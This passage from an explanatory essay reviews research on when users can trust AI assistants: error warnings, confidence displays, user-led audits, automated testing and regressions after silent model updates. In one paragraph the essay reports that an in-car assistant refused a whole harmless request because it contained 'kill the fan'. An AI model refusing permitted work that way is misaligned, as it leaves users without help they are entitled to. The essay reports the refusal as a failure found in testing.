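Warnings about the AI's mistakes helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell them apart without AI, did worse when they saw the AI's answers, and recovered when they were warned that the AI often confused the two. For reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right only 20% of the time, so people could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite answer. But people who were warned about the AI's errors on those reviews did no better on them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that they may not have known what to do with the information.

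The warnings also seem to have increased reliance on the AI for items without a warning, where it was usually right. Participants' trust ratings did not change. A user who has tested her own assistant could write similar descriptions, such as "it often misfiles very short messages", and these would cover preferences the developer didn't know about.

### Answers that take longer to check

WYSIWYT/ML works because a person can judge a message's topic in a few seconds. Language models often produce work that takes much longer to assess. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) examined interactive analysis tools that models wrote in response to users' questions. About 21% of those from GPT-5 did not run, so the user would know something had gone wrong. Others had working controls and numbers that changed, but performed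 the wrong analysis. A user would have to inspect the code or repeat the calculation another way to notice the error.

Coverage is also harder to define. Two contracts may share most of their words but differ in one clause that changes the answer, so a correct summary of one is weak evidence that the assistant will summarise the other correctly. Users still generalise from a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of people doing this across 79 tasks. People's expectations followed consistent patterns, but the models' abilities did not always match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them with questions the models could not answer.

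A model's confidence can still help users choose what to check, but displaying it may not encourage them to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each reasoning step, and others highlighting on uncertain words. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often. Scoring each step led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved participants' accuracy.

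One possible reason is that users treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The scores came from the model's own estimates or word probabilities. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with accurate scores, because current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers. Such confident errors are the surprise failures that the confidence rule missed in 2014, and a user who checks only the highlighted words would miss them too.

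### Audits by users

People can look for particular kinds of failure even when nobody can list the right answers in advance. In user-led auditing, a system's users try inputs, compare the outputs and report problems to its developers. Deng, Wang and colleagues built a tool to support this and had 45 users spend three weeks auditing the image generator Stable Diffusion (*WeAudit*, 2025).

The tool shows the results of two prompts side by side. In an earlier study, a participant asked for pictures of "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S." and "in Africa" to see whether the car changed. Changing one detail at a time can reveal a bias that a single picture could not establish. Users may also notice failures that experts miss. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which people with disabilities found that image generators mostly showed disabled people as lonely wheelchair users.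 But in the study with the car prompts, most participants did not draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to.

Another tool, IndieLabel, extends users' judgements much as WYSIWYT/ML does. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), a user labels a small share of a sentiment classifier's outputs, and the software predicts how she would label the rest. It bases these predictions on patterns in other people's labels, whereas WYSIWYT/ML uses the similarity between messages.

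Park and colleagues' system adds AI assistance to audits of shopping agents. One AI component suggests what to try, another flags possible failures and a third drafts the report. In a study with 71 auditors, the average share of attempts that provoked a failure rose from 4.0% without this help to 14.2% with it. The auditors also tried a wider range of approaches, although the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they explored next. They often accepted the flagged failures and draft reports with few changes. An auditor who does this adds little independent judgement, so the audit can miss the same failures the AI misses.

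Developers can automate more of the search. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) generated varied requests for conversational assistants, including one that controls a car. When a request ended with "kill the fan", the assistant refused the whole request, probably because it treated "kill" as a sign of malicious intent. A BMW expert judged that all the types of failure found in the search were realistic. Like the distance rule, this method goes beyond typical inputs, but it also has to create them because the developer has no existing collection to choose from.

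*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the work of checking by having a language model criticise each answer and then group the criticisms into recurring problems. In one model's answers to school mathematics questions, the tool flagged calculation errors in 13.2% of cases and misunderstandings of the question in 11.8%. These findings resemble the failure descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues tested, but CLEAR is for developers, and its figures are only as reliable as the judging model. Twelve AI practitioners and researchers rated the tool 3.83 for trustworthiness and 4.25 for saving time, and some found its descriptions vague.

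### Tests that go out of date

An assistant that passed a user's tests in June may behave differently in July. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that companies can change a language model they host without changing its name or version. The user may then be wrong about when to rely on the assistant and not know it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this "update opacity" and warns that it is most serious for people who know the old version well.

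An update can improve a model's average accuracy and still make some correct answers wrong. Suppose an old model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and its replacement answers 78. The new model might have corrected 15 wrong answers but missed 7 questions the old model got right, or 10% of the old model's correct answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied such losses in small open models. In one case, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and the new version chose the howler monkey.

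Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers an update would make worse. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the old and new models' word probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. No measure worked best for every task and update. Most require access to both models' internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

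Large updates seem to be riskier than small ones, as *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found for models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. But small updates can also change things users care about. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance on individual requirements got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt did not mention. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it after one minor update.

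*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies that build on a hosted model run a fixed set of tests and block any update that fails them. Individual users usually can't block an update, but they can save some past requests with notes on what a good answer must contain, and run them again when the assistant changes. If an update worsens the answers to 5% of the requests a user cares about, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The notes should cover preferences the user has never written into a prompt, such as short paragraphs, because the assistant is more likely to stop following those after an update.
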